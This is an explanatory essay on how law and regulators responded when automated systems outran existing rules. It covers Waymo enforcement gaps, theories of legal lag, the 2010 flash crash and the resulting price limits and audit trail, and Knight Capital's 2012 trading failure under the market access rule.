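# How law responded when automated systems outran their rules: trading algorithms, internet platforms, benefit decisions and the lessons for AI agents

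## What it means for a system to outrun its rules

Automated systems now do much of the work that people once did, such as trading shares, assessing benefit claims, choosing what appears on a screen and driving cars. Much of the law that governs this work is older than the systems and was written with people in mind. As a result, a system will sometimes behave in a way that no rule anticipated. In other cases, an organisation runs a system in breach of a rule that already existed and was easy to find. Courts, regulators and legislatures have dealt with both problems for decades, and their record is useful evidence of how law may cope with newer AI systems.

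In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The taxi belonged to Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers let it go without a ticket. They could leave a parking ticket on an empty car, but they could cite only a human driver or operator for a moving violation (Newsday, 2025). The traffic code prohibited the U-turn, but the procedure for punishing it depended on there being a person in control, as there had been in every moving car until recently.

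### Four kinds of gap

"Outrunning the rules" can mean at least four things, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes no rule covers the conduct, and competition law may be heading this way. In *Move Fast and Break Things*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2020) notes that a price-fixing case used to require proof of a meeting of minds. Sellers now use software that can watch rivals' prices and adjust the seller's almost at once. Prices may therefore settle where a cartel would have put them although no seller agreed to or intended this, which leaves no agreement to prosecute.

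In San Bruno a rule did exist, but it assumed that someone was in the driver's seat, and automation broke that assumption. Speed can also break the assumptions behind a rule. Chesterman gives the example of divorce files, which were public in principle but kept as a single paper copy in a government office, where an employer or acquaintance was unlikely to come across them. This "practical obscurity", as lawyers call it, protected people's privacy without any rule to that effect, and it disappeared once the files became searchable online. Similarly, trading programs are in theory subject to the same regulations as human brokers, but those regulations did not prevent the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

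Another problem arises when a system changes after a regulator has approved it. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the cars have since received an update to help them deal with dark signals. The update probably improved the cars, but it also made them slightly different from the ones covered by the original permit. Someone has to decide how much a product can change before the earlier evidence of its safety no longer applies.

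That question is most pressing for an adaptive system, meaning one whose behaviour changes after deployment through learning, updates or interaction with other systems. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps with limited human direction. Many agents are also adaptive, but a system that works largely unsupervised does not necessarily change over time, or vice versa.

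Finally, a rule may be clear while nobody applies it. The main example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government demanded payment of welfare debts without the legal power to do so. A new statute does little good in such a case, because the old one already forbade the conduct and nobody was both able and willing to enforce it.

### Does the law simply lag?

The pacing problem is the usual name for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. It arises partly because legislators write for the world as they find it. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later work suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held them to the text, and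 Congress changed it only in 1996. The gap also arises because legal institutions are slow even when they work properly. When a federal appeals court ruled on the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, it was judging conduct some six years old, and the judges remarked that this was an eternity in the computer industry.

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses thinks that describing law as always losing a race with technology hides more than it explains. Most inventions need no new law. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she points out that killing someone with a novel device is murder, just as it is with bare hands. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she recalls that Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

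Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that new technology causes into four types. First, it may require special laws, as when American railways were killing large numbers of workers and Congress made certain safety equipment compulsory in 1893. Second, it may make the meaning of existing law uncertain. In vitro fertilisation made the word "mother" ambiguous by allowing one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child. Third, a rule may cover too much or too little. American courts once admitted business records as evidence only if they were originals or first permanent copies, a test that records on a constantly updated computer could not meet. Fourth, a rule may become obsolete because its justification has gone. Some American states, wanting to keep the range open for cattle, let farmers claim for trampled crops only if they had put up a proper fence. Then barbed wire made fencing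 cheap, farmers enclosed the land, and the statute no longer kept the range open.

The distinction matters in practice because faster lawmaking, the remedy implied by "the law lags", solves only some of these problems. A quicker legislature would have helped the railway workers, but not whoever first wrote "mother" into a custody rule, since no drafter can define a word to fit inventions that nobody has imagined. Bennett Moses concludes from this that lawmakers are to blame for a rule that was badly drafted from the start, but that when technology upsets a sound rule, they may have been slow to respond without having made any mistake at the outset. A statute passed in the first alarm over an invention can also protect established firms and quickly become outdated, in areas where the ordinary law of negligence or contract would have been enough.

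The scheme concerns how well rules fit new conduct, so it is of little help with a case like Robodebt, where the rule fitted well enough and officials went ahead regardless.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a legislature that could act at once would have to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then other technologies depend on it, and firms and users have an interest in keeping it as it is.

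Collingridge still thought people could control technology. Since nobody can forecast harms reliably, he advised preferring technologies that people can correct, so that mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his advice, which also included keeping several technical options open to avoid depending on any one.

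*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by Parson, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest form implies. Regulators did well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with car exhaust, which was cleaned up only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers could build in layers of protection and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment. They struggled where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people would respond to the technology, or where the technology was a loose set of capabilities with no clear boundary. General-purpose software looks more like these hard cases than like car exhaust. Parson also cautions that catching up late counts as success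 only if the damage in the meantime was reversible.

Software does have one advantage on Collingridge's test, because its makers can often correct it cheaply. In October 2021 a test vehicle from the driverless-car company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign after tiny rounding errors caused its driving system to shut down. The company fixed the code, and the federal safety regulator accepted the fix as sufficient for the three vehicles affected, according to the California State Assembly paper. But easy updates also let an approved product turn into a different one. And a patch doesn't change the businesses and habits that have grown up around a system, which were most of what Collingridge meant by entrenchment.

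### Rules, standards and liability

Lawmakers who decide to act must still choose between rules and standards. A rule fixes the required conduct in advance ("no more than 50 kilometres an hour"). A standard states an aim and leaves its application to later judgment ("drive at a reasonable speed"). *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a matter of cost. Rules usually cost more to create because somebody has to work out their content beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

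Technical change can make a rule more expensive than a standard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 10 to draft and 4 each time. After thirty applications both have cost 130, and from then on the rule is cheaper. But if the technology changes after twenty applications and makes the rule useless, the rule has cost 120, when a standard would have cost 90. That is a reason to prefer standards for fast-moving technology, or at least rules that an agency can rewrite without waiting for a legislature.

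Careful drafting does not avoid the choice, although many lawyers recommend "technology-neutral" statutes for this purpose. Bennett Moses tests the idea on car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes excludes any better kind of brake. Requiring a car to stop within a set distance on a wet road is fairer, but would still exclude a future car that brakes poorly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Drafters could keep making the law more general to match its purpose until it reads "All must act so as to preserve human life", but that would not tell manufacturers how to build a car.

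A separate choice is when the law should intervene. An ex ante rule is a requirement that someone must meet before or during an activity, whether or not harm occurs, usually illustrated by a licence. Ex post liability is legal responsibility imposed after harm has occurred, as when an injured person sues. The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that should determine the choice between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

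A small firm can run an automated system that causes far more damage than the firm can pay for, which weakens its incentive to prevent the harm. A firm with $10 million in assets, for example, might run software that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. A safeguard costing $500,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so the safeguard is worth its cost to society. But the firm can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it will not buy the safeguard if it considers only its own finances. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A richer firm can have the same weak incentive if victims are unlikely to trace the harm to it. With $100 million in assets but only a 40 per cent chance of facing a successful claim after causing harm, it expects to lose $400,000 a year, which is still less than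 the safeguard costs.

A rule requiring the safeguard in advance would solve the problem if the regulator knew which safeguard to require. Regulators often do not know, and Collingridge saw that they may have little chance of knowing early in a technology's life. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, therefore finds that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best.

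*The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) argues that liability alone can no longer control the risks of securities trading. Trading firms can easily create risks far larger than they could pay for, and errors spread between markets in seconds. The legal tests also fit badly. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, but people write trading programs before the market opens and nobody decides on each trade. Negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, but a program that has to predict the market will inevitably make some unpredictable errors, so even a careful firm can cause a disaster. The argument has less force where the harm is small relative to the owner's wealth. Alphabet can pay for a car crash, and a shortage of money was not the problem in San Bruno.

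### Five questions

We can compare cases as different as trading programs, message boards, welfare debts and aircraft by asking the same five questions about each. What did the system do? What assumption did the law rest on? What was the first response? What did lawmakers or regulators fix later? What remained unsolved?

California law assumed that a car had a driver, so it did not fit a driverless car that made a U-turn. The early response to such cars was improvised, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend or revoke a company's permit but had no milder power. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet when cars from another company, Cruise, blocked emergency crews in 2023.

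California's legislature had already acted when the San Bruno officers made their stop. A 2024 statute created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which an officer can issue to the manufacturer. The notices became available on 1 July 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), eight years after the state began allowing cars without drivers in April 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also announced that the department had gained the intermediate powers it had lacked, which let it limit a company's fleet size or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars operate.

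Part of the problem remains. Critics of the 2024 statute, cited in the trucking magazine Land Line, objected that it did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to pass one on. The regulations partly answer the first objection, since the DMV investigates and can restrict or withdraw a permit. The second is harder to dismiss, because the manufacturer has to report the complaint against itself by forwarding the notice, normally within 72 hours. A better procedure also does not make the cars drive better. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that earlier corrective measures had not stopped such incursions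 from recurring.

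## The 2010 flash crash, price limits and the audit trail

By 2010 much American share trading was algorithmic, meaning that a computer program decided the timing, price, size or handling of orders. The main protection against a collapse was still a halt in all trading, which the exchanges had introduced after the crash of October 1987. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger that halt.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. Staff from the two federal agencies investigated the crash together and published joint findings on 30 September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists those findings, a preliminary report from May 2010 and an advisory committee's recommendations from February 2011.

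### The afternoon of 6 May

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-Mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $55,000, and investors used it to bet on the whole market, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading 500 separate shares. Bad news from Europe had unsettled investors all day. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, reports in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that orders to buy the E-Mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40 p.m.

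At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect its large share portfolio against further losses. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the staff findings quoted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*.

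This setting was not obviously reckless, because a seller who accounts for only a small share of trading should not move the price much if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, heavy trading was not a sign of many willing buyers. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try never to hold much. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought from the fund, and they sold largely to each other. The fund's program counted all of these trades as volume. The staffs found that in one 14-second stretch these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

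In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep them. The fund would need about 83 minutes to sell everything at the first rate and under 17 at the second. The actual sale took about 20 minutes. The same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to complete a sale of the same size, when its traders also took account of price and time.

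The program could not have caused such a surge unless other people's trading had sped up as well. For its sales to keep growing on their own, each contract it sold would have had to change hands more than eleven times within a minute, because 9 per cent of eleven is just under one. With less reselling, its sales would rise and then level off. If each contract changed hands five times, for example, and other trading stayed at 10,000 a minute, the program's sales would settle at about 1,640 a minute instead of 900.

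The selling soon reached the stock market. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-Minis and sold shares or exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-Mini and the best-known ETF tracking the same index had each dropped about 5 per cent in five minutes, and the remaining orders to buy E-Minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts.

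At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had built it to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, when they were about to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete trades. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction. The price steadied and began to climb.

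Many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest point. Berman's colleagues interviewed the firms that normally stood ready to buy, and learned that most had pulled back. Prices had moved so fast that the firms hit their own automatic limits on losses and holdings, and their staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the country, were down 23 per cent at one point, and Berman was astonished that buyers across the whole market had not put up $25 million for them at that discount. A minute later the shares were down 36 per cent, and they then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

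Other shares traded at a penny. Market makers, firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell, could meet their duty to quote by offering one cent for a share. Nobody expected to trade on these placeholder "stub quotes", but once the genuine buyers had gone, they were the best bids left, and automatic sell orders from ordinary investors went through at those prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They chose the 60 per cent cut-off after the event, so a sale at a 59 per cent discount was not cancelled.

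### The dispute over the cause

The staffs treated the fund's order as the trigger. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected the next day that the order made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume and that the fund sold more than half of the order while the market was rising. It added that the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell most steeply. CME Group had a commercial interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures are hard to dismiss.

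They are also compatible with the staffs' account. Berman replied that investigators claimed the order had gradually changed what other traders did over several minutes, and that they had never expected the price to follow the fund's individual sales. The fund's share of sales was also low partly because the program based each minute's sales on the previous minute's volume, so it fell behind whenever trading surged. If volume jumped from 10,000 contracts in one minute to 50,000 in the next, the program would sell 900 in the second minute, or 1.8 per cent. CME Group was right, though, that others did most of the selling in the steepest part of the fall.

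The order's size is also better judged against how much intermediaries were willing to hold until longer-term buyers appeared than against the day's volume. Kirilenko and colleagues could measure this because they had records of every E-Mini trade over four days, with the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour, counting those that bought and sold throughout the day but held little as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of those as high-frequency traders. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold almost 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders, who could offset the risk by selling shares, bought most of the difference.

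Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, and tested whether the relationship on the three previous days still held during the crash. It broke down for the slower intermediaries but, in the study's best-known result, barely changed for the high-frequency traders as prices fell.

The programs could still do harm. Just before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Even on normal days they tended to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. They made about 34 per cent of all purchases in which the buyer accepted a waiting seller's price, but 58 per cent of those for the last hundred contracts before a price rise. Kirilenko and colleagues caution that prices and holdings affect each other, so their regressions cannot show which caused which.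 The results do suggest that programs can behave much as usual and still take part in a crash when an unusually large order arrives. The crash is hard to treat as a matter of fault, because the fund's order was lawful and most of the other programs were doing what they did every day.

In April 2015 the authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from Hounslow in west London, of spoofing. He had used a program to place large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel. Fake sell orders make other traders expect a fall and lower their prices, and the spoofer then buys cheaply. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's program ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market.

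Congress did not ban spoofing by name in futures markets until July 2010, in the Dodd-Frank Act, so Sarao's conduct on 6 May was illegal only if it broke older prohibitions on fraud and manipulation. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.8 million from a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) announced a separate civil settlement, in which he admitted adding to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash and agreed to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had helped the government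 find other manipulators.

Sarao probably did not cause the crash. Two academics and a former SEC commissioner, Joseph Grundfest, examined the day's trading by the millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused it (Fortune, 2016). Sarao also spoofed the same market for years, and no other day ended like 6 May. His admission carries some weight, but it came in a settlement, so no court had to test how much difference his orders made. Most likely, a very large and badly designed order reached the market when traders were nervous and buyers already scarce, other programs then amplified the fall, and Sarao probably made it slightly worse.

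Kirilenko and colleagues could not have settled the question of spoofing, because their data covered only completed trades and spoofing consists mostly of orders that never become trades.

### Price limits

On 6 May the law provided for a collapse of the whole market, but not for a sudden gap in trading. A circuit breaker, an automatic pause when prices move beyond a set limit, would stop all share trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10 per cent. The Dow fell just over 9 per cent at its lowest point that day. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because the exchanges did not apply that first threshold after 2:30 p.m. No limit applied when a single share fell from $40 to a cent.

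The SEC and the exchanges began with a quick trial. From June 2010, if the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The exchanges soon extended the trial to about a thousand companies and some ETFs. Berman reported that it had paused about a dozen stocks by October, enough to reveal its faults. For example, trading paused only after somebody had traded at the bad price.

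In December 2010 a new rule ended stub quotes by requiring market makers to keep their quotes close to the best price on the market, within 8 per cent for most large companies during most of the day. The SEC also adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

A system called limit up-limit down replaced the trial from April 2013. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes. For a large company's share that has averaged $50, a 5 per cent band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. If the lowest price that any seller will accept drops to $47.50 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and then holds an auction to restart it. Smaller companies have wider bands.

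The band slows a fall but does not limit its total size. If the share trades at $48 for five minutes, the average becomes $48 and the lower limit moves down to $45.60. The price can therefore keep falling if the share really is worth less. Berman accepted that such a limit treats the symptom and not necessarily the cause. It does not stop a fund from selling too fast or bring back buyers who have withdrawn.

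The market-wide halts also changed in 2013. They are now based on the S&P 500 and are triggered by smaller falls. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 per cent from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

### How the limits performed

The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when a slump in Chinese shares set off heavy selling around the world. The S&P 500 dropped about 5 per cent soon after the opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. But the limits on individual securities paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and most of the pauses were in ETFs.

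Market makers price an ETF from the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had opened late or were themselves paused, so market makers could not be sure what the funds were worth and either offered very low prices or stopped trading. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. Each pause was reasonable for the share concerned, but together the pauses removed the information that market makers needed to price the funds.

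The rules for restarting trading then slowed the recovery. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* reports that the SEC found 60 per cent of the pauses came as prices were rising from their lows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund's holdings were worth $50 a share, but too few buyers had arrived by the end of a pause, so the fund reopened at $35. With a 10 per cent band (the rules doubled the usual width just after the opening), nobody could pay more than $38.50. Buyers who knew the real value would push the price up to that limit and, after 15 seconds, trigger another pause, so a safeguard against bad prices kept the price too low for longer. Some exchanges also restricted how far the restarting auction could move the price.

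The exchanges revised the procedure in 2017. If the auction would leave too many orders unmatched, the listing exchange now extends the pause and widens the range of prices at which trading can restart, and the other exchanges wait for it to reopen. The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019, after a six-year pilot that let regulators see the design fail in practice before they committed to it.

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, market-wide halts stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time after the index had fallen 7 per cent. On the first three days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on the 16th it finished 12 per cent down. Investors were reacting to very bad news that a pause could not change, so these further falls do not mean the halts failed. In 2010 a five-second pause had been enough to steady the E-Mini because little had happened to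 justify its price. The 2020 halts gave people time to check their positions and enter new orders, and trading restarted in an orderly way each time, though nobody knows how those days would have gone without the halts.

Price limits are also automated and can fail. On 3 June 2024 a faulty software update sent incorrect price bands to the New York Stock Exchange, and trading in about 40 securities paused unnecessarily. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which had been trading above $600,000, briefly traded at $185.10. The exchange cancelled those trades the same day.

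### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Investigators in 2010 had been slow to work out what happened because nobody had a complete audit trail, a time-ordered record from which regulators can reconstruct who did what. The E-Mini trades on a single exchange, so the CFTC could collect its data in a few weeks. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own data formats, so a dedicated SEC team needed three months to build one database. Even then the team mostly analyzed the data minute by minute, although many firms were trading in milliseconds. Berman told an industry audience that with a proper audit trail he could have given his speech months earlier.

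The SEC had already proposed one on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. SEC commissioner Uyeda (2023) gives the later dates. The commission adopted the requirement, known as Rule 613, in July 2012 and approved a detailed plan in November 2016. The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, became fully operational only in July 2024. It tracks each order for shares or share options from the moment a broker receives it through every change, cancellation and trade.

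The audit trail took fourteen years, and much of the delay arose because Rule 613 did not give the job to a single body. It required the stock exchanges to build the system jointly with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises brokers. The exchanges were competitors and had little to gain from the project. They hired a contractor, Thesys, which missed its deadlines, and in 2019 they replaced it with a subsidiary of FINRA.

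Running the database also cost far more than forecast. The SEC had relied on an estimate of $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The SEC decided what to record, while the exchanges and FINRA ran the system and expected brokers to pay for most of it. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) quotes SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, complaining that its members would bear over 80 per cent of the cost but have no part in governing or designing the system. The brokers had an obvious interest in paying less, but they were right that this kind of arrangement gives those who choose the specifications little reason to keep costs down.

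In July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's approval of the funding plan. The exchanges' joint company proposed much the same formula again in September. Johnson (2025), a lawyer writing to the SEC on FINRA's behalf, said it did so over FINRA's objections. The law firm Katten reports that in December the company proposed changes that would save between $55 million and $73 million a year on the audit trail. Even the larger saving would leave the cost at about three times the original estimate.

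Privacy has been a second source of opposition. A database that links orders to customers helps investigators find a manipulator who uses several brokers. It also records what millions of law-abiding people buy and sell. Hackers may want those records, and the government can search them without suspecting anyone in particular. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* (2020) tried to strengthen the database's security, but critics wanted the commission to stop collecting the information. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports complaints of "Orwellian" threats to investors' privacy.

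The critics won much of this argument. In 2026 the SEC permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to the CAT (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data had strengthened the case against collecting it. The change reduces the damage a breach could do, but it also makes it harder to identify who acted, because an investigator who finds a suspicious pattern must get the name from another source.

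The SEC is now trying to change who runs the audit trail. On 16 April 2026 it published a concept release, a document that asks for views before an agency drafts a rule, and it received hundreds of comments. In a letter that August, SEC chair Paul Atkins told the exchanges that many investors and firms wanted the commission to take more responsibility for managing and funding the audit trail (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He had instructed staff to draft a proposal to repeal Rule 613 and have firms report directly to the commission. He expected the transition to last until late 2027.

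The commission issued that proposal on 20 November 2026. Under it, the SEC would take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting largely the same information under a new rule, 17a-26. Atkins has said that the costs "ballooned beyond belief", yet he chose to keep most of the data, which suggests that the SEC finds it useful. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that FINRA, SIFMA, several exchanges and the trading firm Citadel had supported public funding when the SEC asked for views in April. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027 and has given no date for a final rule.

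With public funding, the government would both design the audit trail and pay for it, which should help keep costs down. But the record of every American share order would then depend on Congress's annual budget. Exchanges also worry about their access to the record. Nasdaq and Cboe, which both run exchanges, have asked for equal access because they use the data to police their own markets.

The proposal would leave two of the gaps investigators faced in 2010. The first is in timing. According to Legis1, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. If one firm's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 slow, their records of the same instant will be a tenth of a second apart. High-frequency traders can react to each other many times in that interval, so investigators may still be unable to tell from those records which firm moved first. The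 second gap is that the CAT covers shares and options but not futures, where the flash crash began. Although the Chicago exchange already had detailed records of E-Mini trading in 2010, the authorities took almost five years to charge Sarao.

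## Knight Capital and the controls required of trading firms

Price limits take effect at the exchange, after a bad order has arrived. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. Six months after the flash crash, the SEC made such checks compulsory for American brokers. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because it lacked some of the checks the SEC required.

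### The market access rule

Most investors reach a stock exchange through a broker. Before 2010 some brokers let customers use the brokers' exchange identifiers to send orders straight to the exchange, bypassing the brokers' checks. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, compared this to lending a car to a friend with no licence and letting him drive alone (Langton 2010, *SEC bans ‘unfiltered’ access to markets*). The commission voted unanimously on 3 November 2010 to end the practice (SEC 2010).

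The new rule, 15c3-5, also covers orders that brokers place with their own money. A broker must set a credit or capital limit in advance for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and its systems must refuse any order that would break the limit. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million, has bought $8 million of shares and has orders for another $1.5 million waiting. A new order for $1 million would take the total to $10.5 million, so the system must block it. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is wildly wrong or they duplicate earlier orders.

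The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to keep these checks under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer cannot loosen them. Each broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

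The rule requires brokers to have automatic limits, but the limits only have to meet the standard of being "reasonably designed", and each broker chooses its own numbers. Letting brokers choose makes sense, because a limit that suits a global bank would be meaningless for a small firm, but it also makes each broker the first judge of whether it has complied. Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011 and the rest from 30 November.

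### Forty-five minutes on 1 August 2012

The fullest account of Knight's failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to the market. It split a customer's order, known as the parent, into smaller child orders for different exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched the function on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

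In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. It wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting on each order, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with only the old code.

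From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The systems sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

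When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders with the reused flag and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. In 45 minutes Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

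Staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, presumably because they suspected it was causing the problem. The old code then ran on those servers too, and more orders activated Power Peg.

The unwanted shares were piling up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second that morning, fast enough to pass that limit in under a second. But Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. Its main monitoring screen relied on people to notice problems. The screen did not show the limits, so the people watching had to remember them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Even a loose automatic limit, such as a hypothetical $500 million for the whole firm, would have stopped SMARS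 after about three and a half minutes at the average rate.

### A rule that was already in force

Existing law already covered Knight's failure. The market access rule had applied for more than a year, and it specifically required brokers to block duplicate orders and orders that would take the firm past its capital limit. The SEC had foreseen this kind of accident quite precisely, but Knight had not complied with the rule.

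Knight did review its controls before the rule took effect, but only superficially. Its compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Most of Knight's checks came before orders reached SMARS, so they could not catch an error that SMARS made.

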